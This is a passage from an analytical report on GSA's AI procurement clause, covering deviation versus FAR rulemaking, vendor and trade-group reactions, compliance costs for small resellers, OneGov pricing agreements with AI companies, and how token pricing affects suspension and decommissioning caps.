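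By the time GSA proposes a rule, contractors will have signed the current text and copied it into agreements with hosts and developers. GSA may then be reluctant to change wording that its contractors have adapted to. This is the strongest practical reason to object to a deviation, even one that followed a fair amount of consultation.

Recent practice suggests that the wording can still change. The council that writes the FAR has also been issuing deviations first and proposing rules later. Covington says the council's proposed rule on negotiated contracts makes "some notable changes" to the earlier deviation. Companies will have better evidence next time. After a year under the clause, a vendor could report how many suppliers refused to sign and give GSA the specific costs the agency asked for in July, such as what the vendor spent on separate logs.

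If the final rule differed from the September text, a vendor might have the September text in one contract and the final rule in another until GSA amended the older contract, and its suppliers would have to follow both.

#### No government-wide clause

The FAR appears to have no equivalent clause. In October, Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reported that no federal acquisition rule covered how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids. That gap concerns the government's own use of AI more than its purchases from vendors, but it shows how little the FAR covers AI. In April, Bradley thought a government-wide rulemaking would probably follow GSA's clause.

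A FAR clause would close one of the easier ways around GSA's terms, which is to sell to departments that buy on their own contracts. A vendor that does this now gives up the convenience of the Schedule, and each department may ask for something different. A large developer can afford to negotiate with ten departments, but a small company may well spend less dealing with one demanding clause than with ten milder ones.

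### The warning that vendors will stay away

In October, about a week after GSA issued the text, the Alliance for Digital Innovation warned that parts of the clause could make it harder for technology companies to take part in the public-sector market. The trade group told Will that it was still working through the implications, and it did not say that any member planned to leave.

Palantir went further in the summer and called for GSA to withdraw the rule, but it was writing about the June draft. In October, Palantir and Nvidia did not respond to Will's requests for comment, and Microsoft declined to comment. This is weak evidence of their views on the clause. Nvidia had got most of what it wanted on open models, so it had less to complain about. Palantir got less, but it sells a great deal to the government and may prefer to press its case in private. Any of the three may also not have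 finished reading the clause.

Trade groups have an incentive to predict that companies will leave the federal market, because they risk nothing by making the prediction and it may win better terms. The prediction is still plausible for some companies, because many software firms make only a small share of their sales to the federal government and can decide that separate logs and extra supplier agreements aren't worth the trouble.

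#### Why size matters

Much of the cost of complying does not depend on how much a company sells, because the company has to read the clause, question its host, obtain attestations and test the product whether it has one government customer or fifty.

If the reseller in the example order keeps 5% of the $4 million paid over four years, it earns $50,000 a year. If it spends $60,000 a year on a part-time compliance manager and testing, it loses $10,000 a year on the order before any other expense. A competitor with ten similar orders earns $500,000 a year. Because it uses the same developer and host for all of them, its compliance costs might be $120,000 a year, which would leave $380,000 before other expenses.

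These figures are invented, but the difference between the two companies doesn't depend on the exact numbers. That difference explains why the PSC asked GSA in August for a phased timetable and lighter burdens. GSA gave companies only three weeks between issuing the clause and making it mandatory in new solicitations, although Schedule contractors have had longer.

Small companies are more likely to change how they sell than to leave the market. A company that makes a document tool but has no compliance staff can let a large reseller hold the contract in return for a share of the price. The company still has to accept the clause if it handles the agency's files, but the reseller can supply the forms and deal with the contracting officer. Agencies would keep the product but pay somewhat more for it. They would also depend on fewer sellers, even though the policy was partly meant to prevent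 lock-in.

### The OneGov agreements

Through its OneGov programme, GSA negotiates government-wide prices directly with technology companies. Several AI companies have signed or renewed OneGov agreements since the summer, which at first sight contradicts the warning that vendors will stay away.

Anthropic's earlier agreement offered Claude for $1 per user. In September the company extended that offer to 31 October (Will 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). On 27 October GSA announced the replacement, a 40% discount on Anthropic's per-token charges with no minimum purchase. OpenAI had moved to charging for usage in its new agreement the month before, according to Wilkinson. Google was still offering Gemini at $0.47 per agency until 15 November, and GSA had not said what would follow.

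The newest participant is a much smaller firm from Maryland. Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, reported on 23 October that it would discount its software licences and pilots until 30 September 2028.

Neither Wilkinson nor Konkel reports whether the agreements contain the clause, and the announcement dates don't show whether they do. GSA announced both agreements after the rule took effect on 19 October, but whether the clause is mandatory depends on when GSA issued the solicitation. (US)AI's agreement came only four days after the rule took effect, so any solicitation for it was almost certainly issued earlier. If Anthropic's discount is an amendment to an existing contract, the contracting officer could decide whether to add the clause, and Refresh 34 could still add it later.

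The agreements are therefore weak evidence that the clause has not deterred either company, but they do not prove that either has accepted it. Both companies could read the issued text before GSA announced their deals, and GSA had already said that it would add the clause to the Schedule. A company that expected to leave over the terms would have had little reason to promise discounts for almost two years, as (US)AI did.

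Anthropic is also in a better position to comply than most vendors. It trains its own models and controls how it uses the resulting data, so it can promise, without asking a supplier, not to train on government files. If it accepts the clause, that will be weak evidence that a reseller of another company's model can accept it too. (US)AI would be a more useful test, particularly if its platform relies on models from other companies.

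Charging by the token makes the suspension power and the cap on decommissioning costs matter more to vendors. A suspension would have cost Anthropic almost nothing when it charged $1 per user, but now it would immediately stop the agency's payments.

Suppose an agency sets a ceiling of $2 million on a token order and has used $300,000 when it terminates for cause. The 25% cap is $500,000 if the ceiling counts as the value of the order, and $75,000 if only actual use counts. That difference could determine whether the order is worth taking for a small vendor.
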